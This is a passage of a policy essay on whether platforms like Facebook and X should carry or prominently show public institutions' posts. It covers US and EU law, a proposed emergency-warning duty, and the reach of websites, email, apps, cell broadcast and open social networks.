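Suppose a county sheriff's Facebook page has 10,000 followers, and a must-carry duty obliges Facebook to publish whatever he posts. At 5:30 one morning he posts an order to leave the riverside. Over the next hour, 4,000 of his followers open the app. Facebook's software predicts that the post will get few replies and places it about thirtieth in their feeds. One in ten scrolls that far, so 400 people see it. Facebook has obeyed the law, because it accepted the post, left it up and showed it to anyone who visited the page.

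A rule against discrimination would not help if Facebook scored every post with the same formula, because the sheriff's order would have ranked low just as a bakery's post would. A chronological feed would put the order first for someone who opened the app at 5:31, but by 6:30 dozens of newer posts might appear above it. Only a prominence duty, which requires a platform to make certain content easy to find, would raise the order's reach from 400 people to about 4,000. Even then, the order would miss the 6,000 followers who were asleep, and it would reach campers who never followed the sheriff only if the duty covered everyone in the area.

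Florida tried to regulate ranking directly with a 2021 statute that bars large platforms from using "post-prioritization" on posts by or about political candidates, which it defines as placing content ahead of, below, or more or less prominently than other content. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida observed that no platform could comply without shutting down, since every post in a feed is above or below another. Florida's lawyers replied that the rule requires chronological order, but the judge doubted that legislators had meant to let candidates flood every feed. A law that promised prominence to all official posts would run into the same problem whenever the county, city, school district and weather office all posted at once.

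### The main proposals

K. Sabeel Rahman, an American legal scholar, would apply utility rules by function, not by industry. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (Rahman, 2018) calls a good infrastructural if, roughly, a second supplier would struggle to match it (scale), people need it for much else that they do (necessity), and they cannot protect themselves if the owner treats them badly (vulnerability). Facebook may meet the necessity condition for one council and not for the next, but a regulator would probably have to classify the company once for the whole country.

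Rahman proposes three remedies for infrastructural goods. Regulators would oversee the company that provides them. "Firewalls" would separate activities that create a conflict of interest, much as a law might stop a railway from trading in the goods it carries. The state would also offer its own alternatives, called public options. For official communication, the public option is the most interesting remedy because it would reduce dependence, while the other two would make it safer. Rahman also wants regulators to answer more directly to the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *From Private Bads to Public Goods* makes a related case about Facebook, Google and Amazon, and presents utility rules as a complement to antitrust law.

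In *Utilities for Democracy*, Simons and Ghosh (2020) propose regulating how platforms rank content. They argue that the algorithms of Facebook and Google have become part of the infrastructure of public debate because they order the news and information citizens use to make collective decisions. A duty to serve would not limit this power over ranking, so they want regulation to bring it under public control. They disclose that one of them was a paid consultant to Facebook when they wrote and that the other had worked there as a policy adviser.

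#### Justice Thomas and the hotel

The most influential American argument for treating platforms as common carriers came out of a dispute over Donald Trump's Twitter account. In April 2021 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that Trump could not block his critics there. Justice Clarence Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University*, agreed with that decision, but he found it odd to call an account a government forum when a private company could abolish it. Twitter had cut Trump off from everyone on the platform, far more people than the few he had blocked.

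Thomas compared using the account to talking with constituents in a hotel bar. The hotel controls the bar, so officials there can ask it to remove a pest. By contrast, an agency that rents a hotel conference room for a public hearing controls that room, and cannot throw out people who criticise its plans.

He then suggested that legislators could limit the company's right to exclude by treating platforms either as common carriers or as public accommodations, which include businesses such as inns and theatres regardless of their market share. This would make an official's account more secure, but it would also make the account more like the conference room, so citizens whom the official blocked would have a better case against the official. Thomas said only that there was a "fair argument" for treating some platforms this way, and no other justice joined his opinion.

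#### Texas, Florida and Ohio

Texas and Florida both passed laws regulating platforms that year. The Texas law covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and forbids them to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint. Censoring includes removing a post, "de-boosting" it or denying it equal visibility. A platform that removes a post must give the user a reason and allow an appeal, which it has 14 days to answer. Florida's law protects political candidates and journalistic enterprises. It also requires platforms to apply their standards consistently and to give a "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or altering a post.

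Neither law was designed for public institutions, and the main provisions would do little for them. The Texas rule on viewpoint discrimination would not cover a road-closure notice that reaches few people because nobody replies to it. The procedural provisions are more useful. A 14-day limit on appeals would have spared Bitche almost half of its 25 days without a page. Florida also requires platforms to disclose view counts, which would help a council estimate how widely a warning had been seen.

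Ohio went to court instead of legislating. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, sued to have Google Search declared a common carrier, complaining that Google favoured results that served its own profits. A county judge let the case go ahead, a ruling Yost's office celebrated in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022), but the suit failed four years later.

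Proposals to regulate platforms as utilities have little new momentum. Eric Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, calls common carriage a fad of around 2020 that most of its supporters have since dropped. Goldman, a law professor, has opposed such laws throughout, but recent legislation partly supports his account. States have turned to other rules, such as Virginia's limit on the hours minors may spend on social media.

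### Monopoly, entrenchment and control

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could, as with water pipes. Platforms do not fit this description well, because people use several at once and a council can post the same notice on five of them in a few minutes. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the government had not proved that Meta is a monopolist, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it.

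Thomas replies that alternatives matter only if they are comparable, since a traveller can always swim the river instead of paying at the toll bridge. He thinks network effects mean that dominant platforms have no comparable alternatives. He may be right about Facebook in some towns, but hardly about X in Britain, where most online adults do not use it. The case for utility status is therefore weakest for X, the platform whose owner worries public bodies most.

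Utility regulation can also protect the regulated company. Thomas notes that in exchange for carriers' duties, American governments gave them favours, including franchises that kept competitors out and protection from some lawsuits. A regulated Facebook might pay for a large compliance department that a new rival could not afford. A law guaranteeing that every evacuation order appeared on Facebook would protect the company further, because residents would have another reason to keep their accounts and councils would be less inclined to build an alternative. Rahman's public options partly answer this objection, provided the state actually funds them.

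The most serious objection is the danger of political control. A regulator would have to decide whether a feed treats people fairly, and the government that appoints the regulator has an interest in the answer. The judge in the Florida case wrote that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the governor and legislators meant to curb what they saw as liberal bias. The problem is worse for official communication, because the state would be ordering a private company to distribute the state's own words. A general must-carry duty for government accounts would protect flood warnings, but today it would also oblige X and Facebook to publish the posts from American agencies that NPR found to contain white supremacist rhetoric.

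### Curation as speech

The courts have concentrated on a different objection, that selecting content is the service a ranked feed provides, so there is no separate neutral service for the law to open up. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in July 2024, the trade association NetChoice challenged the Texas and Florida laws under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

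The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had considered only Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage. They now had to examine what the laws did to other services, such as direct messages, email and online shops. A majority of the justices also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds, and that explanation now governs this area of law.

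The majority's reasoning rests on older cases about people who did not want to carry someone else's message. The Court had let a newspaper refuse to print a candidate's reply and parade organisers turn away a group of marchers, because both were expressing something through what they chose to include. It had not let a shopping centre keep out people with leaflets, or law schools keep out military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools' recruiting offices were expressing anything in that way. The majority put Facebook's feed with the newspaper and the parade because the company's standards, such as those on hate speech and misinformation, determine what the feed contains. It made no difference that the company lets nearly everything through. Texas wanted a better balance of opinion in the feed, but the Court held that a state may not pursue that aim by altering a private speaker's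 choices.

A precedent from the 1990s is more encouraging for must-carry duties. The Court upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, even though choosing channels is also expression. The government wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, not to correct the mix of views. A rule that serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression can survive, and the majority said that many interests concerning social media could meet that test.

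#### Feeds that only follow the user

The justices left open how the law treats an algorithm that simply gives people what they seem to want. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice at all if it tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides what counts as hateful. The privacy group EPIC, which had urged the Court to avoid a broad ruling, stresses these gaps in its article *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*.

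X moved closer to such a feed when it dropped many hand-written ranking rules in 2026, though it still filters out posts that break its standards. Florida argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect such mixed feeds. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this argument because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. But the judge added that a platform whose dominant activity is holding users' attention "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would fail if applied to other platforms. If higher courts agree, the more a company leaves its feed to prediction, the weaker its constitutional defence may become. So far this rests on one judge's remark in a case he sent to trial.

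Other rulings since *Moody* have been mixed. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction against a Mississippi law because the lower court had not examined the facts as closely as *Moody* requires. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports that a federal court in Virginia relied on the same decision in February 2026 to block the state's time limits for minors. Florida's law remains largely on hold, as the parties still follow an injunction in the form that an appeals court approved in 2022. That version does not block the duties to publish standards, announce changes and disclose view counts, which are the parts of the law that would tell a council most about its posts.

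#### Ohio's answer on common carriage

Ohio sued Google in June 2021 to have its search engine regulated as a public utility. A trial judge ruled against the state in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG's Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025), he found that Google does not transport property or offer its results to everyone without distinction. The state's Court of Appeals agreed on 8 June 2026.

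The appeal judges applied Ohio's two-part test, under which a carrier must move other people's goods or messages and must offer to do so for everyone alike. On the first part, they found that a user's query might resemble a telephone call, but Google composes the results page itself, and carriers "do not create the cargo they transport". On the second part, they pointed out that regulators have traditionally policed carriers through their prices, and Google charges searchers nothing. A court would therefore have to review the order of the results instead.

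Ohio also argued that Google had become too important to leave unregulated. The judges accepted that Google has enormous influence but held that this is a reason for legislators to act, not for courts to invent duties. They suggested that the state's concerns might justify a narrow law on transparency or on harms it could demonstrate. They warned that even then, common-carrier status "would not avoid First Amendment scrutiny; it would trigger it". Eugene Volokh, whose blog published the extracts, discloses there that he co-wrote a 2012 paper for Google defending its right to choose its results.

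The reasoning would apply even more strongly to AI assistants, so common-carrier law would do little to help an Arizona official trying to get a chatbot to give the right ballot deadline. Goldman nevertheless predicts, half-jokingly, a second round of lawsuits about AI assistants' answers. The Ohio judges thought that Gmail looks more like a common carrier than search does, though a federal appeals court has questioned even that.

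### When an official's account counts as the government's

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. If a council hides a resident's complaint under one of its Facebook posts, the resident may have a constitutional claim, but ordinarily has none if Facebook hides it. When an official mixes work and private life on one page, courts first have to decide whether the official was acting for the state.

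James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted family pictures and news about the city's Covid-19 response on his Facebook page. He deleted critical comments by a resident, Kevin Lindke, and then blocked him. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an official's posts count as the government's only if the official had actual authority to speak for it and purported to use that authority in the posts. Authority can come from a written rule, such as a city ordinance, or from a long-standing, settled practice. A mayor who merely repeats on a personal page what the city has already announced may be speaking as a private person.

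In *Supreme Court Addresses When Government Employees' Social Media Accounts are State Action*, Goldman expects many disputes about who had authority to say what. Officials can avoid most of them by keeping a separate, clearly labelled personal account. In May 2025 a federal appeals court applied the new test to California school board members who had blocked two parents, a case Goldman describes in *School Board Official Censored Constituent by Blocking Access*. Accounts that belong to an institution are simpler because their ownership is clear. In July 2024 another appeals court ruled against the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, for using keyword filters that hid comments about animal testing from its pages.

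*Lindke* therefore protects citizens' ability to reply publicly to the state, which is some of what Patberg cares about, but it gives public institutions no legal means of acting against a platform.

### European law

The European Union regulates platforms without calling them utilities. Its Digital Services Act gives rights to every user, including legal persons, so a town hall has the same rights as its residents. When a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its rules, it must give specific reasons and say whether software made the decision. The user then has six months to complain free of charge, and large platforms may not use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind the company. Platforms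 must also offer users a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools.

If these rules had been in force in 2021, Bitche could have demanded a reason and a human reply. Users have already won cases under them. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled for Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher whose account X had made hard to find without properly explaining why. But X had restricted his account the previous October, and a delay of nine months would make a flood warning useless. The duty to give reasons also does not cover ordinary ranking. A platform must explain why it demoted a notice for breaking a rule, but not why it ranked one low because its software predicted that few people would react.

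Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Each year they must assess whether their design, including their ranking, endangers things like elections, civic debate, public health or public security, and they must reduce the risks they find. The Commission could argue that a feed that buries evacuation orders is a risk to public security, but it would need evidence that this happens, and for ordinary agencies there is none in the available studies.

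The Act comes closest to a prominence duty in its provisions on crises. The Commission can initiate voluntary crisis protocols, which may provide for platforms to display information from national or EU authorities prominently. These protocols cover only extraordinary circumstances that affect public security or public health, such as a pandemic but not a burst water main. Separately, the Commission can require large platforms to assess and limit their own contribution to a serious threat, normally for up to three months, but the companies choose the measures. In November 2025 the Commission said it would prepare a protocol for incidents and crises as part of its European Democracy Shield. The announcement dealt mainly with coordinated disinformation, not with floods and fires.

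#### Privileges for the media, but not for ministries

Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has given news organisations an advantage over other users. Before suspending a recognised media provider or restricting its content for breaking platform rules, a very large platform must give its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. To qualify, a provider must declare that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, which a ministry cannot truthfully do.

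Extending the privilege to public bodies would be simple and would have helped Bitche, since someone would have had to look at the town's name before the platform removed its page. But legislators wrote the Act partly to protect journalists from governments, and a right that put a ministry's account ahead of its critics' accounts would fit poorly with that purpose. It would be easier to defend a right to fast human review for any account whose loss could endanger people, whether a fire brigade or a volunteer mountain-rescue team runs it.

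Prominence duties follow the same division. EU law allows member states to require that television services of general interest be easy to find, and Germany and Britain apply such rules to the menus of smart televisions. Germany also forbids influential search engines and social networks to disadvantage journalistic content systematically without good reason. In July 2025 Ofcom recommended that YouTube give prominence to British public service broadcasters, and it wanted the government to consider legislation. All these measures favour broadcasters or journalists, and part of the justification is that they are independent of government. The measures help a council only when a newsroom reports its announcement, which gives editors back some control over what the public sees. That may be the healthier arrangement for most official news, but it is too slow for flood warnings.

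### A narrow duty for emergency warnings

A must-carry duty that covered only urgent warnings would avoid many of these objections. In a reasonable version:

- it applies only to alerts about imminent danger to life that an authorised body has already sent through the official warning system;
- each alert names an area and an expiry time, and the platform shows it to everyone there, followers or not, until it expires;
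- the alert appears in a fixed place above the feed, under the name of the body that issued it;
- the platform tells that body how many people saw the alert, and when;
- an independent office publishes every use and can penalise officials who misuse the system.

This is also a prominence duty, since a duty only to carry the posts would still leave the sheriff with 400 readers. Fixing the posts' position above the feed avoids Florida's drafting problem, because the law would not have to specify how posts rank against one another. It also leaves the company's own selection unchanged. Platforms could build this, since Facebook and Twitter have both offered tools that push urgent posts from public bodies to people's phones, and X's published code contains a filter to comply with Brazilian electoral law.

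In the United States, the duty would be more likely than the Texas law to survive in court, though no court has ruled on one. Saving lives is a substantial interest unrelated to balancing opinions, and a labelled banner hardly changes what Facebook expresses through its feed. Broadcasters and cable companies already have to transmit national emergency messages, though carrying most local alerts is voluntary. But the duty would compel a company to deliver a government message, and some judges would apply a stricter test for that reason alone. Courts would probably strike down a broader duty covering all official accounts, and they would be right to do so.

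Abuse is harder to rule out than the list suggests, because a government in trouble can describe a protest as a danger to life. Officials can also make honest mistakes. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. A duty on platforms to carry official warnings would have spread both the false warning and the later correction further.

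The benefit may also be modest. In Kerrville, a required banner would have shown the federal flood warning to people nearby who were using Facebook in the middle of the night, when most people were asleep. Phones and weather radios also carried the warning, so the banner would have alerted only those Facebook users who had missed it there.

That number also matters legally. The cable rule survived because the government could show that local stations needed it. A legislature defending a warning duty would have to show that people miss alerts they would see if the duty were in place. Nobody has measured this, though it would not be difficult. During a scheduled trial of the alert system, a platform could show the banner to a random half of its users in one county and ask both halves the next day whether and how the warning had reached them.

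## Trials of direct channels: websites, email, apps and phone alerts

The case for making platforms carry flood warnings depends on how many people a council can reach by other means. Public institutions already have several direct channels where no platform's feed decides who sees a message, but all of them still rely on private companies, such as search engines, mail providers and phone networks.

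### Websites and web feeds

A public institution can publish a notice on a website it controls, and anyone with a browser can read it without an account. The cost is mostly staff time and hosting, and it rises little with the number of readers.

About two-thirds of GOV.UK's billion visits in 2025 began at an external search engine such as Google or Bing. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, counts only visitors who accept analytics cookies, so the true number of visits is probably higher. By December, 61 per cent of visits came from mobile phones, up from 13 per cent in 2012.

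Visits to travel advice rise steeply when people feel in danger. In early May 2025, as tension grew between India and Pakistan, weekly visits to the India page rose from 1,500 to 54,000. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica that October, visits to the Jamaica page rose from 600 to 22,000. GDS gives the search engines' share of visits only for the whole site, but if the share was the same for the India page, about 36,000 of its 54,000 visits came through a search engine.

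Most of the government's readers therefore reach its site through companies that rank search results, and those companies' AI summaries may answer some people before they get there. This dependence is weaker than dependence on a ranked feed, because someone who searches for "India travel advice" has already said what they want and can type the official address if the results are bad.

Storm Éowyn, in January 2025, is a better test of a website as a warning channel. Searches for the storm's name led people to a GOV.UK press release, which received 2,000 visits. About 4.5 million people in Scotland and Northern Ireland received a phone alert about it. The comparison somewhat understates the web's reach, since many people will have gone to a news site or to the Met Office, Britain's weather service, but few people look for a government press release as a storm approaches.

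A website can also fail. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud service disrupted the site of HMRC, the British tax authority. An institution can guard against this by keeping a copy of its site with a second hosting company, but it cannot do the same for a Facebook page.

RSS lets people follow a website without visiting it. The site lists its newest items in a small file at a fixed address, and a reader app regularly checks the file and shows what is new. Readers don't have to give the institution an email address. Open RSS wants offices to put everything they publish into such a feed, including their social media posts. The White House has two feeds, for news and presidential actions, but its homepage links to neither, although the footer links to its social media accounts.

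Few people use feed readers, so RSS is more useful for copying notices to other channels than for reaching readers directly. A council can publish a notice on its own site, and software can use the feed to send it to email subscribers, local newsrooms and the council's social media accounts. If a copy fails to go out, as many did when Twitter restricted its API in 2023, the original is still on the council's site.

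### Email and text lists

Email reaches people who would not think to check a council's website that day. Once a resident signs up, the council sends each message, often through a contractor, to the resident's mail provider, whose filter puts it in the inbox, a secondary tab or the spam folder. A company therefore still sorts the council's messages, though mainly to catch junk rather than to hold the reader's attention.

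Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove who they are, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. A council that emails everyone about every consultation could raise its complaint rate, and its flood warnings could then end up in spam folders.

*Improving GOV.UK notifications*, apparently several years old, reported that over 700,000 people received email updates from GOV.UK. That is little more than 1 per cent of Britain's online population, and it includes subscribers who don't read the emails. Open rates, the usual measure of readership, have become unreliable because since 2021 Apple's mail app has been able to load a message's images before anyone opens it, which registers as an opened email.

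Text messages are harder to overlook and work without an internet connection, but the cost rises with the number of recipients. At an assumed 3 pence each, sending one text to 20,000 residents costs £600. Texts also go out one after another, so at 50 a second the last resident would get the warning almost seven minutes after the first, which is fine for a burst water main but slow for a flash flood.

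Both kinds of list miss tourists, new arrivals and anyone who never signed up or has changed their number. They can also make public institutions dependent on the company that runs the alert service. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a commercial alert service that many American counties and cities used. The operator had to rebuild it from a backup made in March, so people who had signed up since then were likely to be missing. A council can limit the damage from such a failure by keeping its own current copy of the list.

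### Government apps

An app can combine official pages with phone notifications. The GOV.UK app launched on 1 July 2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores (Markson, 2025, *First app version of GOV.UK website launches*). Users log in and choose topics, and they can also add their council by postcode and opt in to notifications.

A year later the app had over 600,000 downloads, according to GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026), or about one for every 90 people online in Britain. Downloads overstate use. When a reader asked about this under GDS's *Insights from the first five months of the GOV.UK app public beta* (2025), the team replied that 44 per cent of users had come back at least once after first logging in.

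In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that she estimated the app had over 230,000 active users (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). About 135,000 people had agreed to share analytics data, and apparently about 23,000 of them used the app in an average month. If the other users were equally active, roughly 39,000 people used it each month. The government has set no numerical target for growth.

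The app is still new, and GDS has been adding services such as driving and vehicle information, with personalised notifications, which could give people a reason to keep it. But one user complained that it "mostly just links to web pages", and GDS has acknowledged poor ratings in the app stores. About 20 per cent of users open its local section for services such as bin collections and council tax, which suggests that councils could benefit if many more people had the app.

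Apple and Google could also obstruct the app. Their stores distribute it, every notification to an iPhone goes through Apple's servers, and Android apps normally use Google's. In April 2021 both companies refused an update to the Covid-19 app for England and Wales. The update would have asked infected users to share a record of places they had visited, which broke the companies' privacy rules for contact-tracing apps. Many people would agree with the companies on privacy, but two foreign businesses still overruled a health ministry during a pandemic. The ministry could have put the same function on a website without either company's approval.

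### Cell broadcast

Cell broadcast is a warning sent from phone masts to every compatible phone in an area. The message travels in five steps:

1. An authorised body writes the alert and marks the affected area on a map.
2. A government system checks the sender's authority and passes the alert to the mobile operators.
3. Each operator's software works out which of its masts cover the area.
4. Those masts transmit the alert, usually several times, on a channel that nearby phones monitor.
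5. Each compatible phone shows the text and sounds an alarm, in Britain for about ten seconds even if the phone is on silent.

A mast broadcasts an emergency alert to all phones in range at once, so the system needs no accounts or contact list. According to *About Emergency Alerts*, the British government doesn't need to know anyone's phone number or location. *Emergency Alert Test* says that alerts work on all of Britain's 4G and 5G networks without mobile data or wifi. Most of the cost is in building and maintaining the system, and an alert to a million phones costs hardly more than one to a thousand.

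Cell broadcast alerts don't reach phones that are switched off, in flight mode, out of range or too old. BBK's *Cell Broadcast kurz erklärt* (2026), a leaflet from Germany's civil protection office, advises people to keep their phone software up to date, because Android phones need version 11 or later. Apple and Google therefore also have some influence over who receives these alerts, though they cannot rank one alert below another. Power cuts are a bigger danger. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 knocked out much of both countries' mobile service within hours, when people most needed instructions.

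#### What the law requires

Mobile operators already have a duty much like the one proposed for platforms. Since June 2022, Article 110 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) has required them to send public warnings to the people concerned in any member state that has a warning system. *The majority of EU countries are still not complying with the EECC* (2022), from EENA, the European association for emergency numbers, lists two technologies that meet the requirement: cell broadcast and location-based SMS, in which operators text each phone in the area. EENA found that most member states missed the deadline.

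A government may use an alternative, such as an app, if it is as effective. BEREC (2019), the body of EU telecoms regulators, drew up guidelines for judging this. EENA thought an app would rarely cover as many people, and the take-up of the GOV.UK app supports that view.

In the United States, a 2006 statute lets mobile operators choose whether to carry emergency alerts. Those that join must follow federal rules, and all the large ones have joined. Users can switch off most alerts but not national ones.

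#### How many people it reaches

In Britain's first national test of emergency phone alerts, in April 2023, about 7 per cent of compatible devices did not get the alert, according to the BBC's *Around 7% of compatible devices didn't get emergency alert, government says*. Some were switched off or had alerts disabled, and some customers of the operator Three received nothing. The figure excludes incompatible phones and people without phones, so the test missed a larger share of the public. In the second test, in September 2025, tens of millions of phones sounded. Durbin (2025) reported that some people, including a BBC colleague, got a garbled message. The government said it had broadcast the text correctly and had no evidence of widespread errors.

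BBK's *Ergebnisse der Umfrage zum Bundesweiten Warntag 2024* (2025) analysed 162,685 online questionnaires about Germany's national warning test of 12 September 2024. Cell broadcast reached 73 per cent of respondents, and warning apps and sirens each reached 59 per cent. At least one channel reached 97 per cent, and more than one reached 79 per cent. Nine per cent received the warning only by cell broadcast.

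Results differed sharply by region. Cell broadcast reached only half the respondents in southern Saxony-Anhalt, and fewer than 15 per cent in Munich and Berlin heard a siren. Around Cottbus, cell broadcast and sirens each reached 100 per cent of respondents, but some regions had very few respondents, and this appears to be one of them.

The 97 per cent is almost certainly too high for the whole population, because the questionnaire was reached through a link in the warning itself and people without internet access could not answer it. In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents had a warning app. Bitkom's *Warnungen kommen auf dem Smartphone an* (2026), a representative telephone survey by a trade association, found much lower figures this spring. Of smartphone users, 31 per cent had the government's app, NINA, and 20 and 6 per cent had the two best-known alternatives. At most 57 per cent could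 therefore have had any of the three, and probably fewer did, since 18 per cent of users had several warning apps.

Bitkom's figures are more favourable to cell broadcast. In its survey, 86 per cent of smartphone users had received an alert at some time, and only 2 per cent had switched the function off. Since 889 of the 1,004 people surveyed used a smartphone, roughly three-quarters of people over 16 had received at least one alert. A single alert would reach somewhat fewer, because this figure covers several years of tests and emergencies.

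People also need to know what to do when they receive an alert. In the same survey, 55 per cent said they would not know how to react to a warning, and people with a warning app did no better. Clear instructions in the alert would help, as would an all-clear, which Germany has sent by cell broadcast only since November 2025. Officials also have to send the alert in time. During the Valencia floods in October 2024, the regional government sent its phone alert at 8.11 p.m., when the water had already trapped or killed many people.

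### A contaminated water supply, channel by channel

Suppose a town discovers at four in the afternoon that the water supply for 10,000 adults contains bacteria, and it wants to warn them all by six. It uses every channel it has. Cell broadcast reaches 75 per cent of them, about what the German surveys suggest. The other percentages are invented for this example. A text list reaches 20 per cent, an email list 10 per cent, the town's website 5 per cent and its Facebook page 30 per cent.

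Adding these up gives 140 per cent, because many people hear by more than one route. To find what each channel adds, take the channels in order and count only people whom the earlier ones missed:

**newly reached = people not yet reached × the channel's reach among them**

After cell broadcast, 2,500 people still don't know. If the text list covers 20 per cent of them, it reaches another 500, and the same calculation applies to each later channel. Facebook comes last because the aim is to find out how many people it reaches that the other channels don't.

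| Channel | Assumed reach | New people, if channels are independent | New people, if other channels do half as well among those whom cell broadcast missed | New people, without cell broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | 75% | 7,500 | 7,500 | not used |
| Text list | 20% | 500 | 250 | 2,000 |
| Email list | 10% | 200 | 113 | 800 |
| Website | 5% | 90 | 53 | 360 |
| Facebook | 30% | 513 | 313 | 2,052 |
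| **Nobody reached** | | **1,197** | **1,771** | **4,788** |

An app with the GOV.UK app's take-up of about 1 per cent would have added fewer than 20 people in the first case.

Facebook reaches 3,000 people in the first case, but only 513 of them depend on it. The second case is probably more realistic, because people with no phone or a very old one are also less likely to read email or use Facebook. In that case, Facebook adds 313 people, and the number no channel reaches rises to 1,771. Another online channel would not help most of them, so the town would do better to send loudspeaker vans and knock on doors.

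The German test allows a rough check of whether warning channels fail independently. If cell broadcast, apps and sirens had done so, 27% × 41% × 41%, or 4.5 per cent, of respondents would have missed all three. In the test, 3 per cent received no warning, but radio and other channels had also reached some people. Independence was therefore a fair approximation among people who answer online questionnaires, but the people likely to miss several channels at once were the least likely to answer.

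The last column matters most for platform dependence. Many governments reserve phone alerts for danger to life, and officials may decide that a notice to boil water does not qualify. Without a phone alert, Facebook adds 2,052 people, four times as many as in the first case. A town that wants to depend less on Facebook might gain more from clear permission to use phone alerts for contaminated water than from years of recruiting email subscribers.

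#### Whom only a social platform would add

Some of the people whom only Facebook reaches are outside the affected area when a phone alert goes out. Masts send the alert only to phones in that area, so it misses a parent at work in the next town whose children are at home, or a daughter abroad who would ring her elderly father. Others have phones that cannot show alerts, or have turned alerts off. Before the 2023 test, British charities advised victims of domestic abuse who hide a second phone to turn off its alerts.

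These people still have to open Facebook within two hours and find the notice in a ranked feed. Friends can help by sharing it, as some may have done in Khuekkhak. Residents can also ask on the page whether they can shower, and everyone can read the answer, so the town does not have to answer the same phone call hundreds of times.

### Routine information and public discussion

Direct channels work best when people are looking for something or when a danger justifies an alarm. Much official communication fits neither case. A health ministry may want to persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children, but those parents are unlikely to subscribe to its emails. If it used phone alerts, people would turn them off and miss later flood warnings.

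BBK's survey also asked how people had learned the routine news that the German test was coming. Respondents under 40 had most often heard through social media, by a wide margin among those aged 12 to 19. People over 59 relied on radio, newspapers and personal contacts. BBK concluded that young adults can be reached mainly through social media. Respondents could name several sources, so some young people would have heard without social media, but an institution that stopped using it would probably lose contact with more young people than older people.

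Even a major political event draws a limited audience to an official website. In the nine days around the British Budget of November 2025, the five main Budget pages on GOV.UK had 190,000 visits, fewer than four for every thousand people online. Most people heard about the Budget from journalists, which may have served them better, since a government is unlikely to emphasise on its own website who loses money.

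These channels also do little for public argument. A citizen can reply to a council's email, but other citizens cannot see the reply, and nobody can answer a phone alert. Patberg would probably consider this a serious gap. A council could open comments on its own website, but it would then have to moderate them and decide which of its critics to remove.

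## Trials of open social networks for public institutions

Social networks built on open protocols let people reply publicly, which email and phone alerts do not, and no single company has to control these networks. Public institutions have tried two such protocols. ActivityPub links thousands of independently run servers into a network called the fediverse, whose best-known software is Mastodon. The AT Protocol links Bluesky, an American rival to X, with a growing number of other apps. On either network, a well-prepared institution can change providers and keep its name and followers, much as it can move its website to another hosting company and keep the address.

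### One ministry's post on two networks

Suppose a health ministry announces a recall of baby milk to 10,000 followers. On ActivityPub, the ministry can run its own Mastodon server, which stores the post and sends a copy to every server where the ministry has followers. If the followers use 600 servers, the ministry's server sends 600 copies. Each receiving server puts the post in the feeds of the ministry's followers there, newest first, and they can repost it to their own followers.

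No platform company can delete the ministry's original post or close its account. But each server has its own rules, as the glossary in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Dezentrale Social Media Plattformen als Chance fuer ein resilientes Informationsoekosystem* explains. A server's operator can refuse everything from the ministry. If a server with 2,000 of the ministry's 10,000 followers did so, the other 8,000 would still get the recall notice.

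The AT Protocol divides the work among more services, which Open Future's *W-Social* (2026) describes:

1. **Account host.** A Personal Data Server stores the ministry's posts and its list of contacts. The ministry can run one itself or use a company's.
2. **Relay.** This service collects new posts from many hosts and passes them on as a single stream.
3. **AppView.** This service indexes the stream, attaches replies and likes, and prepares what people will see.
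4. **App.** The reader opens an app and chooses a feed. One feed may be chronological, while another may use a ranking algorithm that a stranger wrote.

Moderation services can also label or hide posts. If an AppView's operator hides the ministry's posts, they remain on the host but disappear from every app that relies on that AppView. Readers could switch to another AppView, but few would know they needed to.

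| | ActivityPub, with the ministry's own server | AT Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Ends in the ministry's web domain | Can be the ministry's web domain |
| Stored posts | On the ministry's server | On a host that the ministry runs or chooses |
| Delivery | Directly to followers' servers | Through a relay, often Bluesky's |
| Order of posts | Newest first in Mastodon's home feed | Depends on the feed the reader chooses |
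| Who else can block the post | Each server's operator, for that server's users | The operators of the host, relay and AppView, for everyone who relies on them |

An institution can afford to run some of these parts itself. *Bluesky Report*, a newsletter, put the cost of a relay at about $34 a month and described people using Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure. AppViews and moderation need far more money and staff, so most institutions would have to rely on others for them.

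#### What the web domain proves

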